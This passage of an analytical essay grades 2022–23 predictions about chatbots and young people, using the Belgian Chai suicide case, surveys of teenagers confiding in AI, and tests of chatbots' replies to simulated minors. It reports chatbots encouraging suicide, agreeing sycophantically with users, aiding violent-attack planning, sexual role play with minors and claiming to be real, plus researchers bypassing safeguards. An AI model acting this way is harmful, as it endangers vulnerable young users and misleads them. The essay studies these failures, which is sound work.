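The wellbeing claim needs the strongest evidence. A further rise in teenage distress would not show that chatbots were responsible, since, as Stover noted in 2023, many experts already blamed smartphones and online life for the earlier rise. A survey taken at a single point in time would not help much either. Unhappy teenagers may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so chatbot users could look worse off than other teenagers even if chatbots had no effect on them.

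Part of the response claim is almost certain to be right, because people rarely sue over a harm before it happens. The claim's grade should therefore depend mostly on when the rules arrived.

### The Belgian case

The first-death claim is the easiest to work through in full, because Marcus set a deadline and the relevant case appeared within three months. On 28 March 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre published *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza*, based on an interview with a woman whose husband had died by suicide. The newspaper called the couple Claire and Pierre to protect their two young children.

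Pierre was a health researcher in his thirties. About two years before his death he became extremely anxious about climate change. He put his doctorate aside, withdrew from his family, turned to religion, and came to believe that only technology could avert disaster. For the last six weeks of his life he talked day and night to Eliza, a character on the Chai app. Claire found the conversations after he died. La Libre, which read them, reported that the chatbot went along with nearly all his reasoning and never contradicted him. At one point he suggested sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet.

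Some early reports got the technology wrong. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man commits suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* needed a correction the next day because OpenAI had not made the model. Chai had further trained GPT-J, a freely available model from a group called EleutherAI. In Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023), one of Chai's founders said it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, because Chai itself had made the model "more emotional, fun and engaging".

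Claire was convinced that her husband would still be alive if he had not used the chatbot, and a psychiatrist he had seen occasionally thought so too. Their view is some evidence because they knew him, but neither could know what he would have done without the chatbot. He had also been in difficulty before he used the app. A year earlier, Claire had urged him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him or prescribe treatment.

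Mieke De Ketelaere, the AI expert who put the family in touch with the newspaper, suspected that developers had inserted pieces of human dialogue to make the character more lifelike. In an interview with Lovens (2023), *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, she pointed to casual phrases such as "Work sucks". These phrases are weak evidence, since a model trained on human conversation can produce them on its own. De Ketelaere also asked what would happen if children or teenagers came across a chatbot like Eliza, but she did not make a prediction.

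Reporters for another Belgian newspaper, De Standaard, tested the app by posing as a depressed user and talking to a character they had created. *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) reports that the character tried to cheer them up a few times, then encouraged suicide, and that the app never referred them to a crisis service. A co-founder replied that the company had never intended to harm anyone and was working hard to make the app safe. The test makes it more plausible that the app contributed to Pierre's death, but it can't establish that it did.

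The first-death claim can be graded without settling what caused Pierre's death. Two people with direct knowledge of Pierre linked his death to a chatbot, and an established newspaper published their view in 2023. La Libre did not give the date of his death, but it was probably in early 2023, because Claire had been a widow for only a few weeks. There seems to be no earlier case. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) keeps a count of suicides linked to chatbots, and the count starts in March 2023. The claim therefore passes the strict reading, and its grade is **borne out**.

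In a later essay, *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, Marcus also called his prediction "on-target". He was right, but the prediction was narrow. It did not single out minors, and Pierre was an adult, so the case offers no evidence about how often teenagers come to harm. Grading the prediction as correct also does not mean that the chatbot caused the death. Marcus had expected the cause to be hard to establish, so the lack of proof does not make his prediction wrong. When the case appeared, he wrote that the chatbot was certainly not wholly responsible.

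### Scoring a probability

A verdict of right or wrong ignores how confident the forecaster was. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, takes confidence into account. For a single yes-or-no event it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster who averages worse than that would have done better to toss a coin and admit it.

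Squaring the error gives forecasters a worse score for exaggerating. Suppose a type of event happens 70 percent of the time. A forecaster who always says 0.7 will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who always says 0.9 to sound surer will average 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is no better than always saying 0.5.

One forecasting question about harm from language models opened the day before Marcus's prediction appeared in WIRED. Metaculus' *Will Chase Bank send a notice to customers about updates* (2022) asked whether, before 2024, the bank would tell customers about new security measures and cite scams that could be attributed to language models. The site's users put the chance at 10 percent. The bank sent no such notice, so the forecast scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01.

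Marcus's prediction can't be scored that way because he gave no probability. If he thought a death in 2023 was 90 percent likely, his score would be 0.01. If he thought it was 30 percent likely but worth a warning, his score would be 0.49. We can't tell from his published words which is closer.

Even if Marcus had given a probability, one correct prediction would not have shown that he was a good forecaster. If an expert is right nine times out of ten and a guesser is right half the time, one correct prediction raises the odds that the speaker is the expert by a factor of only 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. Ten correct predictions in a row raise those odds by a factor of about 357, provided that the predictions are independent and about equally hard.

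The difficulty of the prediction also matters. Muehlhauser points out that anyone can build an impressive record by forecasting near-certainties, and recommends comparing forecasters with a simple baseline. Chai told Vice that it had 5 million users, which allows a rough baseline here. If 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, roughly the rate in many countries, about 500 people in a group that size would die by suicide in a year even if the app had no effect on anyone. For Marcus to be right, one grieving family had to blame a chatbot and tell a newspaper. That was probably more likely than it sounded in December 2022, though nobody seems to have done this calculation at the time.

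Forecasts of rare events are hard to score. Friedman (2025) makes this point about national security in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, where the important events are too infrequent for easy statistical evaluation and officials seldom state their uncertainty explicitly. Suppose two people forecast a rare harm, one at 1 percent and the other at 0.1 percent. If it doesn't happen, their squared-error scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001. Both scores look excellent, although one person thought the harm ten times as likely, and it would take a great many such forecasts to tell who was closer.

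### Hindsight bias

Because of hindsight bias, people who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. One of the best-rated forecasts in Kahn and Wiener's list was the pervasive business use of computers, which now seems too obvious to deserve credit. But the same list included human hibernation for months or years. As Muehlhauser notes, nobody polled experts on those 100 items at the time, so it is hard to say which would have seemed obvious in 1967.

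Hindsight can also make forecasters remember a prediction as more specific than it was. After the Belgian case, Marcus wrote that he had predicted "this specific scenario". His original prediction specified a death and a year, with suicide as one possibility. A grader should use the original wording, never the author's later summary.

### Vague words

Some forecasts are never proved wrong because they are too vague to test. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, thinks prominent pundits learn to write this way. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) says they master "appearing to go out on a limb without actually going out on a limb" by describing something vivid without giving conditions, a time frame or a likelihood. This protects their reputations when events turn out differently than they expected.

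Vague words can mislead even when nobody is being evasive. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) recounts how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff judged in 1961 that an invasion of Cuba by exiles had about a 30 percent chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", and he took that as encouragement. When the forecasting company Good Judgment asked workshop participants to put a number on the same phrase, their answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent, according to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*.

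The warning from Google's safety experts that users' wellbeing could suffer was also too vague to grade. With millions of users, some will certainly feel worse after a year, and the word "could" means the warning would hold even if none did. The experts may still have had good judgement, but a warning this vague can't demonstrate it. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, found the trend-watcher John Naisbitt's forecasts too vague to score, yet suspected that he had a better overall grasp of the future than most of the others in the comparison.

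### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. In late March 2023 De Standaard sent Chai a screenshot of one of its chatbots encouraging suicide. A few days later the company replied with a screenshot of a new message directing users who mentioned suicide to a crisis service. If that message saved lives, it also reduced the number of deaths that could count towards Marcus's "hundreds or thousands". A grader who looked only at the total would then mark him down, even though publicity had helped to reduce the danger.

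But forecasters can also use the same argument as an excuse. When Vice tested Chai after the change, the app still produced very harmful replies about suicide, so we would need more evidence to credit the new message with much. A fair grader would note what changed and when, and compare products or countries that adopted a safeguard with those that did not. A forecaster who claims to have prevented a harm should be able to name the safeguard and show that it worked, because otherwise no failed warning would ever count as wrong.

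## How many young people came to confide in chatbots

The use claim was that large numbers of teenagers would confide in chatbots. Several teams have surveyed young people, and their figures range from 2.7 percent to about two thirds, so a company or a campaigner could cite a real survey that suits them. That spread makes it hard to grade what should be the easiest of the seven claims, since researchers can ask teenagers directly.

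### What the researchers asked

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reported that 12 percent of American teenagers had ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 16 percent for casual conversation. Far more had used one to look for information (57 percent), get help with schoolwork (54 percent) or have fun (47 percent). The figures come from a survey by Pew Research Center, which recruits families mainly by drawing home addresses at random. They roughly match O'Brien's 2023 prediction that most teenagers would treat Snapchat's My AI as a slightly better Google.

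Common Sense Media asked about confiding in two ways. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) asked teenagers about "AI companions", defined as digital friends or characters for conversations that feel personal and meaningful. Seventy-two percent had used one and 52 percent did so at least a few times a month, but only 12 percent used one for emotional or mental health support. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) asked children how often they used AI for "discussing your feelings or personal problems". Of those who used AI, 37 percent had done this.

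Two other American studies included young adults. For a paper in JAMA Pediatrics, McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 (AJMC, 2026; Becker's Behavioral Health, *1 in 5 youths, young adults seek mental health advice from AI*). They found that 19.2 percent had used chatbots for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed (HealthDay, *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots*, 2026). An earlier survey in JAMA Network Open had put the share at 13.1 percent (Dolan, *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots*, 2025). With a sample the size of the newer one, chance would usually move the figure by only two or three points, so the rise is probably real.

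The highest figure comes from the Jed Foundation (2026), an American suicide-prevention charity, which surveyed students in 21 schools and school districts that take part in its programmes. It announced in July that nearly three in five had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. The lowest comes from a survey of 24,132 students in England, of whom 2.7 percent had used general-purpose AI for mental health support in the past year. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a Rithm Project survey finding that 18 percent of American teenagers use AI for personal and relational support.

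| Survey | People | Dates | Use in question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English student survey | 24,132 students | Not given | General-purpose AI for mental health support, past year | 2.7% |
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 Americans aged 13–17 | April–May 2025 | AI companions for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 Americans aged 13–17 | September–October 2025 | Chatbots for emotional support or advice, ever | 12% |
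| Rithm Project, in Hopelab | American teenagers | Not given | AI for personal and relational support | 18% |
| JAMA Pediatrics study, in HealthDay | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21 | November 2025 | Chatbots for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 Americans aged 9–17 | March 2026 | AI for discussing feelings or personal problems, ever | 37% of AI users, about 32% of all |
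| The Jed Foundation | Over 5,500 American middle and high school students | October 2025–April 2026 | AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% |

### Why the figures differ so much

Most of the spread among the American figures comes from how the questions were worded, since answers vary almost as much within a single survey. In the results the Jed Foundation released in July, a little more than one in ten students talked to AI for companionship, nearly a third asked it for relationship or problem-solving advice, and nearly three in five used it when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. The same students answered all three questions, so the differences can't be due to their age, their country or how the charity recruited them.

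The question about feeling stressed produces the largest figure because it covers students' use of AI for any purpose while stressed. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes McKenzie Craig, a 17-year-old who uses a chatbot to put her tasks in order when she has too much to do. She would probably count towards the Jed Foundation's three in five but not towards Pew's 12 percent. Arjun Sharda, who is 15, was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT "Will I be OK?" He was using it as a confidant, but he might not describe that to a pollster as emotional support.

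The figure of two thirds also comes from the Jed Foundation's survey. In October, NPR reported that nearly two thirds of the students used chatbots both for schoolwork and "as companions, or when they are stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed". A question that offers so many alternatives counts more people than a narrower one would. The foundation also seems to have changed how it counts, since in July it said that four in five students had used some type of AI, and in October that 90 percent had used a chatbot, which is only one type.

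The same NPR article includes another two-thirds figure, which doesn't measure confiding. It comes from a separate survey of 1,211 children aged 9 to 17, described in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). In that survey, 65 percent had used AI in their free time for any purpose, as had 36 percent of 9-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Readers could easily mistake this result for confirmation of the first survey.

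The phrase "mental health support," used at the bottom of the range, is narrow and rather clinical. A girl who complains to ChatGPT about her best friend is confiding in it, but she may not think the conversation has anything to do with mental health. The JAMA Pediatrics study partly avoided this problem by naming ordinary feelings such as anger and nervousness.

The English question had two other limits, which probably matter less. It covered only the past year, but chatbots are so new, and their use has grown so fast, that most teenagers who have ever confided in one must have done so recently. It also covered only general-purpose chatbots, but those are the ones teenagers use most. English students may simply confide in chatbots less than American students do. To find out, someone would have to ask the same students both the English and American questions.

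The word "companion" was also ambiguous. Robb and Mann told respondents that it could include ChatGPT if they used it as a companion, and acknowledged that some might have counted homework help by mistake. Robb told Education Week (2025) that the numbers might be a bit inflated but that it was "likely still a lot of kids". Pew's results suggest the inflation was more than slight. Five months later, only 64 percent of teenagers told Pew they ever used a chatbot of any kind, fewer than the 72 percent who had reported using a companion. Some of the gap could come from teenagers who tried one once and stopped. Even so, the 72 percent can't be read as the share who have used an app like Replika.

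Percentages also depend on whom the researchers leave out. Common Sense Media's 37 percent is a share of children who use AI. Those children made up 86 percent of the sample, so the share of all children is 0.37 × 0.86, or about 32 percent. The difference is smaller in Pew Research Center (2025), where 67 percent of teenagers who had heard of chatbots said they used one, or 64 percent when teenagers who had never heard of them are included.

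That still leaves a wide gap between Pew's 12 percent and Common Sense Media's 32 percent, although both surveyed national panels within six months of each other. Common Sense Media's sample included younger children, who confide less, so the gap between the teenagers in the two surveys is even wider. "Discussing" a problem is broader than getting support for it. Common Sense Media also asked how often children did this, on a scale from "never" to "almost constantly", and 14 of its 37 percentage points came from children who did it less than once a month. A scale like that may remind people of a single conversation they would otherwise have forgotten.

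Teenagers may answer differently depending on who might see their answers. Pew and Common Sense Media reached them through their parents, and 58 percent of the parents in Pew's survey were not OK with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot. In the JAMA Pediatrics study, Becker's Behavioral Health reports, 63.3 percent of those who had sought such advice had told no family member, friend or other trusted person. Some of them would presumably also leave it out of a survey sent through a parent's email. The Jed Foundation reached students through schools, which may have made them more candid, but those schools had joined a mental health programme and may not be typical.

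### Choosing a figure, and the grade

The best way to choose among these numbers is to write out the full claim and find a survey that covers the same people, period, activity and product. Pew's 64 percent is the right figure for the claim that most American teenagers use chatbots. The claim that children regularly confide in AI requires a figure for frequency. In Common Sense Media's census, 13 percent of AI users, or about 11 percent of all children aged 9 to 17, discussed their feelings with AI at least once a week. None of these figures measures how many teenagers use a chatbot in place of a therapist, because the researchers did not limit their questions to people who needed a therapist.

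Pew's question comes closest to the use claim, and its 12 percent just passes the strict reading of one in ten, with a margin of error of about two points either way for a share that small. The Rithm Project's 18 percent is clearly above the threshold, as are Common Sense Media's figures, which work out at roughly 35 percent of all 13- to 15-year-olds and 44 percent of all 16- and 17-year-olds. The JAMA Pediatrics figure also supports the claim but includes people up to 21. Young adults seem to confide more than teenagers do: Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives a share well above the 12 percent for teenagers.

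The use claim is therefore **borne out**, at least in the United States. The English figure is below even the lenient threshold of one in twenty, but it leaves out too much of what counts as confiding to change the grade. If "large numbers" means one in four, the claim holds under Common Sense Media's wording but not under Pew's.

All these panels are weakened by low response rates. Pew's was 1.2 percent and Common Sense Media's about 4 percent, counting people who declined at any stage. Weighting can correct for age or income, but not for the possibility that families who answer surveys are more or less likely than others to have a child who talks to a chatbot.

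### Who confides most

In Pew's survey, McClain and colleagues found that 21 percent of Black teenagers had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, compared with 13 percent of Hispanic and 8 percent of White teenagers. The survey doesn't explain this gap, though Black teenagers were also more likely than White teenagers to use chatbots in general. Boys and girls used chatbots for much the same things.

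Children who find it hard to make friends are also more likely to confide in AI. Common Sense Media found that among children who used AI, 48 percent of those who had serious trouble making friends had discussed their feelings with it, compared with 31 percent of those who had no trouble. The gap between lonely children and others was almost as wide. The pattern fits Shazeer's description of Character.AI's users, but nearly a third of the children who made friends easily had confided in AI too.

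The evidence on age is less consistent. In the same census, 29 percent of AI users aged 9 to 12 confided in chatbots, compared with 48 percent of those aged 16 and 17. The Jed Foundation found that high school students used AI more overall, but that middle school students were more likely to use it when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. The two surveys measured different things, so both results could be right.

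### Friends, parents and professionals

Most young people still prefer to confide in a person, though Kushnir worried that children would confide in chatbots instead. In Common Sense Media's census, 56 percent of children said they would talk first to a trusted adult about feelings or personal problems, 32 percent to a friend and 5 percent to a chatbot. Among children who rated their happiness at six out of ten or lower, 16 percent chose a chatbot.

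Teenagers who use AI companions generally haven't given up their friends. Robb and Mann found that 80 percent of them spent more time with friends than with AI, and 6 percent spent more time with AI. This is what Pennebaker expected. However, a third of these users, or about a quarter of all teenagers surveyed, had taken something important or serious to an AI companion instead of a real person. Half of that third had done it only once or twice.

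These figures suggest that chatbots mostly add to the people in a teenager's life but replace them in some conversations, including some important ones. It is harder to tell what teenagers would have done without chatbots. A boy who asks ChatGPT about something embarrassing might otherwise have gone to his mother or told nobody. In Robb and Mann's survey, 12 percent of users said they used companions partly because they could say things they wouldn't tell friends or family, so at least some of these conversations probably had no human alternative.

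There is less evidence about professional help. *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era*, a Jed Foundation report written with Surgo Health, draws on a survey of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. It distinguishes young people who use AI as a tool, as a bridge to other support or as a substitute for care. In Common Sense Media's census, 39 percent of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI said a chatbot had told them where to get mental health support. The census did not establish how many of them went.

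### Chai's forecast of an AI best friend

Chai's forecast had to come true by September 2025 at the latest. On a strict reading, that required half of all people to consider a chatbot a best friend. On a lenient reading, it required only half of some especially enthusiastic group, such as American teenagers, to consider a chatbot a friend of any kind.

The forecast fails both. In the spring of 2025, 9 percent of the teenagers in Robb and Mann's survey used or saw AI companions "as a friend or best friend", so the share who considered one a best friend must have been lower. Nothing suggests a jump before the deadline. In March 2026, only 11 percent of young AI users told Common Sense Media that they sometimes felt AI understood them better than most people did. Including adults would probably not change the result, since even among Americans under 30 only one in five got emotional support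 from chatbots in February 2026. The grade is **not borne out**.

A survey found that 52 percent of teenagers were regular users of AI companions by May 2025, which is very close to Chai's number. But Chai's forecast was about AI best friends, a much stronger relationship than using a companion a few times a month. In the same survey, 46 percent of the teenagers saw AI companions as a tool or program.

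### Confiding in general-purpose assistants

Many of the people who talked about AI friends in 2023, including Kuyda, Shazeer and the partners at a16z, were thinking of companion apps, but teenagers mostly used general-purpose chatbots. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) found that 59 percent of American teenagers used ChatGPT, 23 percent Gemini and 20 percent Meta AI. Only 9 percent used Character.AI, the one companion app in the Pew survey, though the share was 14 percent in households earning less than $75,000 a year.

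Pew did not report which product teenagers had confided in, but the available figures allow a rough estimate. Even if every Character.AI user confided in it, they would make up only 9 percent of teenagers, while Common Sense Media's figures imply that well over a third have discussed their feelings with an AI. Other companion apps could explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it. When Common Sense Media asked children which AI tool they used most, 40 percent named ChatGPT and 24 percent named one of Google's, and no companion app was named often enough to appear in the results.

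Snapchat's My AI has also become less prominent. In the same census, only 2 percent said they used a social media chatbot most, a category that includes My AI, Meta's chatbot and Grok. A parent or regulator who watched only apps marketed as companions would therefore miss most of the conversations in which young people confide in chatbots.

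## Whether chatbots gave minors dangerous or sexual replies

In March 2023, testers posing as two teenagers got bad advice from Snapchat's My AI, then a new chatbot. The content claim was that chatbots in general would give minors dangerous or sexual replies despite safeguards. Researchers have since posed as teenagers on most of the popular chatbots and sent them thousands of messages. Meta has also released a figure on what its chatbots told real minors, which outside tests can't measure.

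### Sexual role play on companion apps

In February 2023, before anyone had tested My AI, the Italian data protection authority acted against Replika. It objected that the app gave children replies unsuitable for their age, and cited complaints about sexual content in app store reviews. Luka, the app's owner, said it excluded minors. Luka removed erotic role play that month, then restored it in March for existing adult users. Most of the forecasters could have known about this case, so it doesn't show that their predictions were right.

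Character.AI was harder to control because its users write the characters. In lawsuits filed from October 2024 onward, parents alleged that some of these characters had drawn children into sexual conversations. The company said it took safety seriously, and in December 2024 it announced a separate model for teenagers, meant to steer them away from romantic and suggestive content.

The following spring, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab assessed the companion apps Character.AI, Replika and Nomi. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) concluded that nobody under 18 should use such apps. The chatbots engaged in sexual role play with people of any age, according to The Markup (2025), and one would play out a scene between an adult and a minor. Darja Djordjevic, one of the Stanford researchers, was surprised by how quickly the conversations became explicit.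 Fortune (2025) reported that the companions readily suggested that users harm themselves or others, and routinely claimed to be real and to have emotions, despite disclaimers.

Nomi and Replika answered that their apps were for adults only, and Character.AI pointed to the protections it had added for teenagers.

### Meta's rules and its own count

These replies broke the companies' stated rules, but Meta's internal rules allowed some romantic talk with children. In August 2025, Reuters described a Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what its chatbots could say. It allowed them "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, but a spokesman said the passages were erroneous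 and inconsistent with company policy, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

Harris predicted in 2023 that companies could not screen every conversation. He did not predict that a company would give written approval for dangerous or sexual replies to minors, although his "Race to Recklessness" comes close to predicting it.

In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that its testers had got Meta's chatbots to engage in sexual role play while using accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests manufactured and gave a rare figure from real use. It said that over 30 days, sexual content had made up 0.02 percent of the replies its chatbots sent to users under 18.

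That is one reply in 5,000, far below the rate in any test, but it means that real minors received such replies. At that rate, a teenager who got 50 replies a day would receive a sexual one every 100 days on average, although these replies were probably concentrated among users who steered the conversation that way. Nobody outside Meta can check the figure or how the company defined sexual content.

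### General-purpose assistants in 2025

Teenagers mostly confide in general-purpose assistants, so tests of these assistants matter more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns for stricter regulation, ran the best-known test. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) describes three invented 13-year-olds: a girl with suicidal thoughts, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy interested in alcohol and drugs. Researchers wrote 20 prompts for each and held conversations of up to two hours. ChatGPT gave dangerous advice about self-harm within two minutes.

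The researchers then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 more times through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use a model directly. They judged 53 percent of the 1,200 replies harmful. Of the harmful replies, 47 percent included a follow-up suggestion, some of which encouraged the user to go further.

The test was narrower than the total of 1,200 suggests, because it used only 60 different prompts, all on dangerous subjects. It also used the API, which bypasses the ChatGPT app, so the 53 percent is a better measure of the model's behaviour than of what a child with a teenager's account would see. The original conversations, however, took place in ChatGPT accounts. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of them and reported in PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) that the chatbot typically gave a warning and then provided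 detailed, personalised plans anyway. OpenAI said it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and handles sensitive situations.

In April 2025, the news site TechCrunch registered ChatGPT accounts as belonging to minors and got the chatbot to write graphic erotica. OpenAI confirmed the failure, called it a bug and said it was deploying a fix.

By November, Common Sense Media and the Stanford lab had tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts on all except Claude, which is for adults only. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) covers 13 conditions, including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. The testers sent single messages and held long conversations in which the symptoms emerged gradually.

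The chatbots handled explicit statements about suicide much better than before, and they often answered single messages appropriately. But in long conversations their performance "degraded dramatically". They missed signs of psychosis or an eating disorder that were spread over several messages, or attributed them to ordinary physical complaints. According to Education Week, Meta said the testers had finished before it introduced important updates, and OpenAI said the assessment overlooked safeguards such as crisis hotlines, break reminders and alerts to parents. The assessment had explicitly excluded parental alerts, which might bring an adult into the conversation but would not improve the chatbots' replies.

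CCDH also worked with CNN on a test about violence. In November and December 2025, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys on ten chatbots and acted out 18 scenarios, including school shootings and bombings. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave practical help about 75 percent of the time and discouraged violence in 12 percent of cases. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 percent of the time, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half of the requests. My AI did better than most, but the test didn't repeat the questions about parents, sex and secrets that My AI had answered badly in 2023.

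### Why safeguards give way

Companies usually train a chatbot partly by having people compare or rate sample replies, then adjusting the model to produce more of what those people liked. People tend to like being agreed with, so the model learns to agree, which researchers call sycophancy. This does little damage in a conversation about holiday plans, but it can harm a 14-year-old who says that nobody cares about her, because she needs someone to question that belief.

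On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users complained that the chatbot had begun to flatter them absurdly and praise bad ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It thought this had weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may have made the problem worse in some cases.

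OpenAI's usual tests had not caught the model's sycophancy. The updated model scored well, and people who tried it in a limited trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. User approval is a poor way to detect flattery because people often approve of it. OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. The episode was not specifically about minors, but teenagers used the same model.

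Role play creates a different problem because a language model continues the text in front of it. If it has been playing a jealous boyfriend, its most likely next line is something a jealous boyfriend would say. Developers can train the model to refuse even when that breaks the scene, or add a filter, but filters work best on obvious wording. In *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, a research body within Common Sense Media, found that ChatGPT refused open declarations of romance. But when a message only implied that it and the user were a couple, it sometimes answered as the partner. It also sometimes said that it would not act out a violent scene and then did so in the next sentence.

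Long conversations weaken safeguards too. The model normally bases each reply on the earlier messages as well as the newest one. After several hours, its safety instructions are a tiny part of the text it works from, and dozens of friendly, compliant replies have set a pattern for it to continue. OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. It said that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later.

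Some of this carries over into the next conversation, because the chatbot stores details about the user and can bring up a breakup or a bad week without being asked. Common Sense Media warned in its November 2025 assessment that this memory creates a false sense of an ongoing therapeutic relationship. It could make a teenager feel known, and therefore less inclined to talk to anyone else. But the testers were judging the design and did not measure whether teenagers became more attached.

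### The tests of 2026

The problem persists in newer models, though some fail much less often than others. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models with 500 prompts and found failure rates from 2 to 58 percent. A model failed if it helped with a harmful request, encouraged a harmful relationship, or did not direct the user to help when it should have. The user is a child in difficulty in only four of the benchmark's 12 risk areas. In the other eight, the user is someone trying to exploit a child, so a model's overall score depends heavily on how it responds to predators and swindlers.

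The researchers calibrated three AI models against the judgements of parents and clinicians, then used them to grade the replies. When a second parent judged the replies to 30 of the prompts, the two parents agreed 78 percent of the time, compared with about 54 percent expected by chance. A difference of a few points between two models therefore doesn't mean much, but the gap between 2 and 58 percent is far too large for such disagreement to explain.

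*CAREBench* measures how often replies are unacceptable, but not how bad they are. That suits a test of subtle failures, but a rate of 10 percent could mean a few missed referrals or something much worse. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested models on 100 multi-message conversations that combined ten kinds of risk with ten ways a risk can develop as people talk. Even the best model often failed when the simulated teenager appealed to their relationship.

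The most detailed evidence on a single product comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tested ChatGPT in July and early August 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts it knows or suspects belong to teenagers. The institute then ran the same prompts again, more than 4,000 in all.

ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual role play that testers openly asked for, both before and after the launch. It also generally declined to help with self-harm or dangerous dieting, and clinicians judged much of its advice sound. Its main failure was that it often did not direct teenagers to help. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in 33 percent of its replies to those prompts before the launch and 23 percent after it. For those about suicide and self-harm,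 the share fell from 88 to 77 percent.

Counting only hotlines makes the change look worse than it was. The share of replies that named a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical resource fell only from 77 to 74 percent, and the share that encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent. ChatGPT gave crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which needed them. After the launch, it rarely asked follow-up questions, even when the answers might have shown whether the teenager was in immediate danger. It still talked about its interests and preferences in ways that OpenAI's rules for teenagers discouraged.

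The institute cannot be sure that the teen mode caused any of these changes, because OpenAI may have altered the underlying model over the same weeks. OpenAI disputed the findings, saying in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that much of the testing may have taken place before parental controls were fully active. That is a serious objection to the institute's results on parental alerts, but it doesn't obviously explain why the chatbot named fewer hotlines. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it assesses, so its harsh rating of ChatGPT is harder to dismiss as hostility.

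Six weeks later, CCDH published a much worse result. It judged 41 percent of ChatGPT's replies to simulated children harmful, and 82 percent when its researchers used simple techniques to get around the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The harmful replies included suggestions for self-harm, which the institute had generally not obtained. Each group used its own prompts and its own definition of a bad reply, so both results could be correct. A teenager who keeps trying after a refusal would probably get more harmful replies than one who accepts it.

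| Test | Chatbots | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH, August 2025 | ChatGPT | 60 prompts from three invented 13-year-olds, each sent 20 times | 53% of 1,200 replies harmful |
| Common Sense Media and Stanford, November 2025 | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI | Single messages and long conversations about 13 conditions | Often good on single messages, much worse in long conversations |
| CCDH and CNN, in Engadget, late 2025 | Ten chatbots | 18 scenarios about planning violence | Practical help about 75% of the time |
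| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues, June 2026 | Seven leading models | 500 prompts, some from children and some from people targeting them | 2% to 58% of replies unacceptable |
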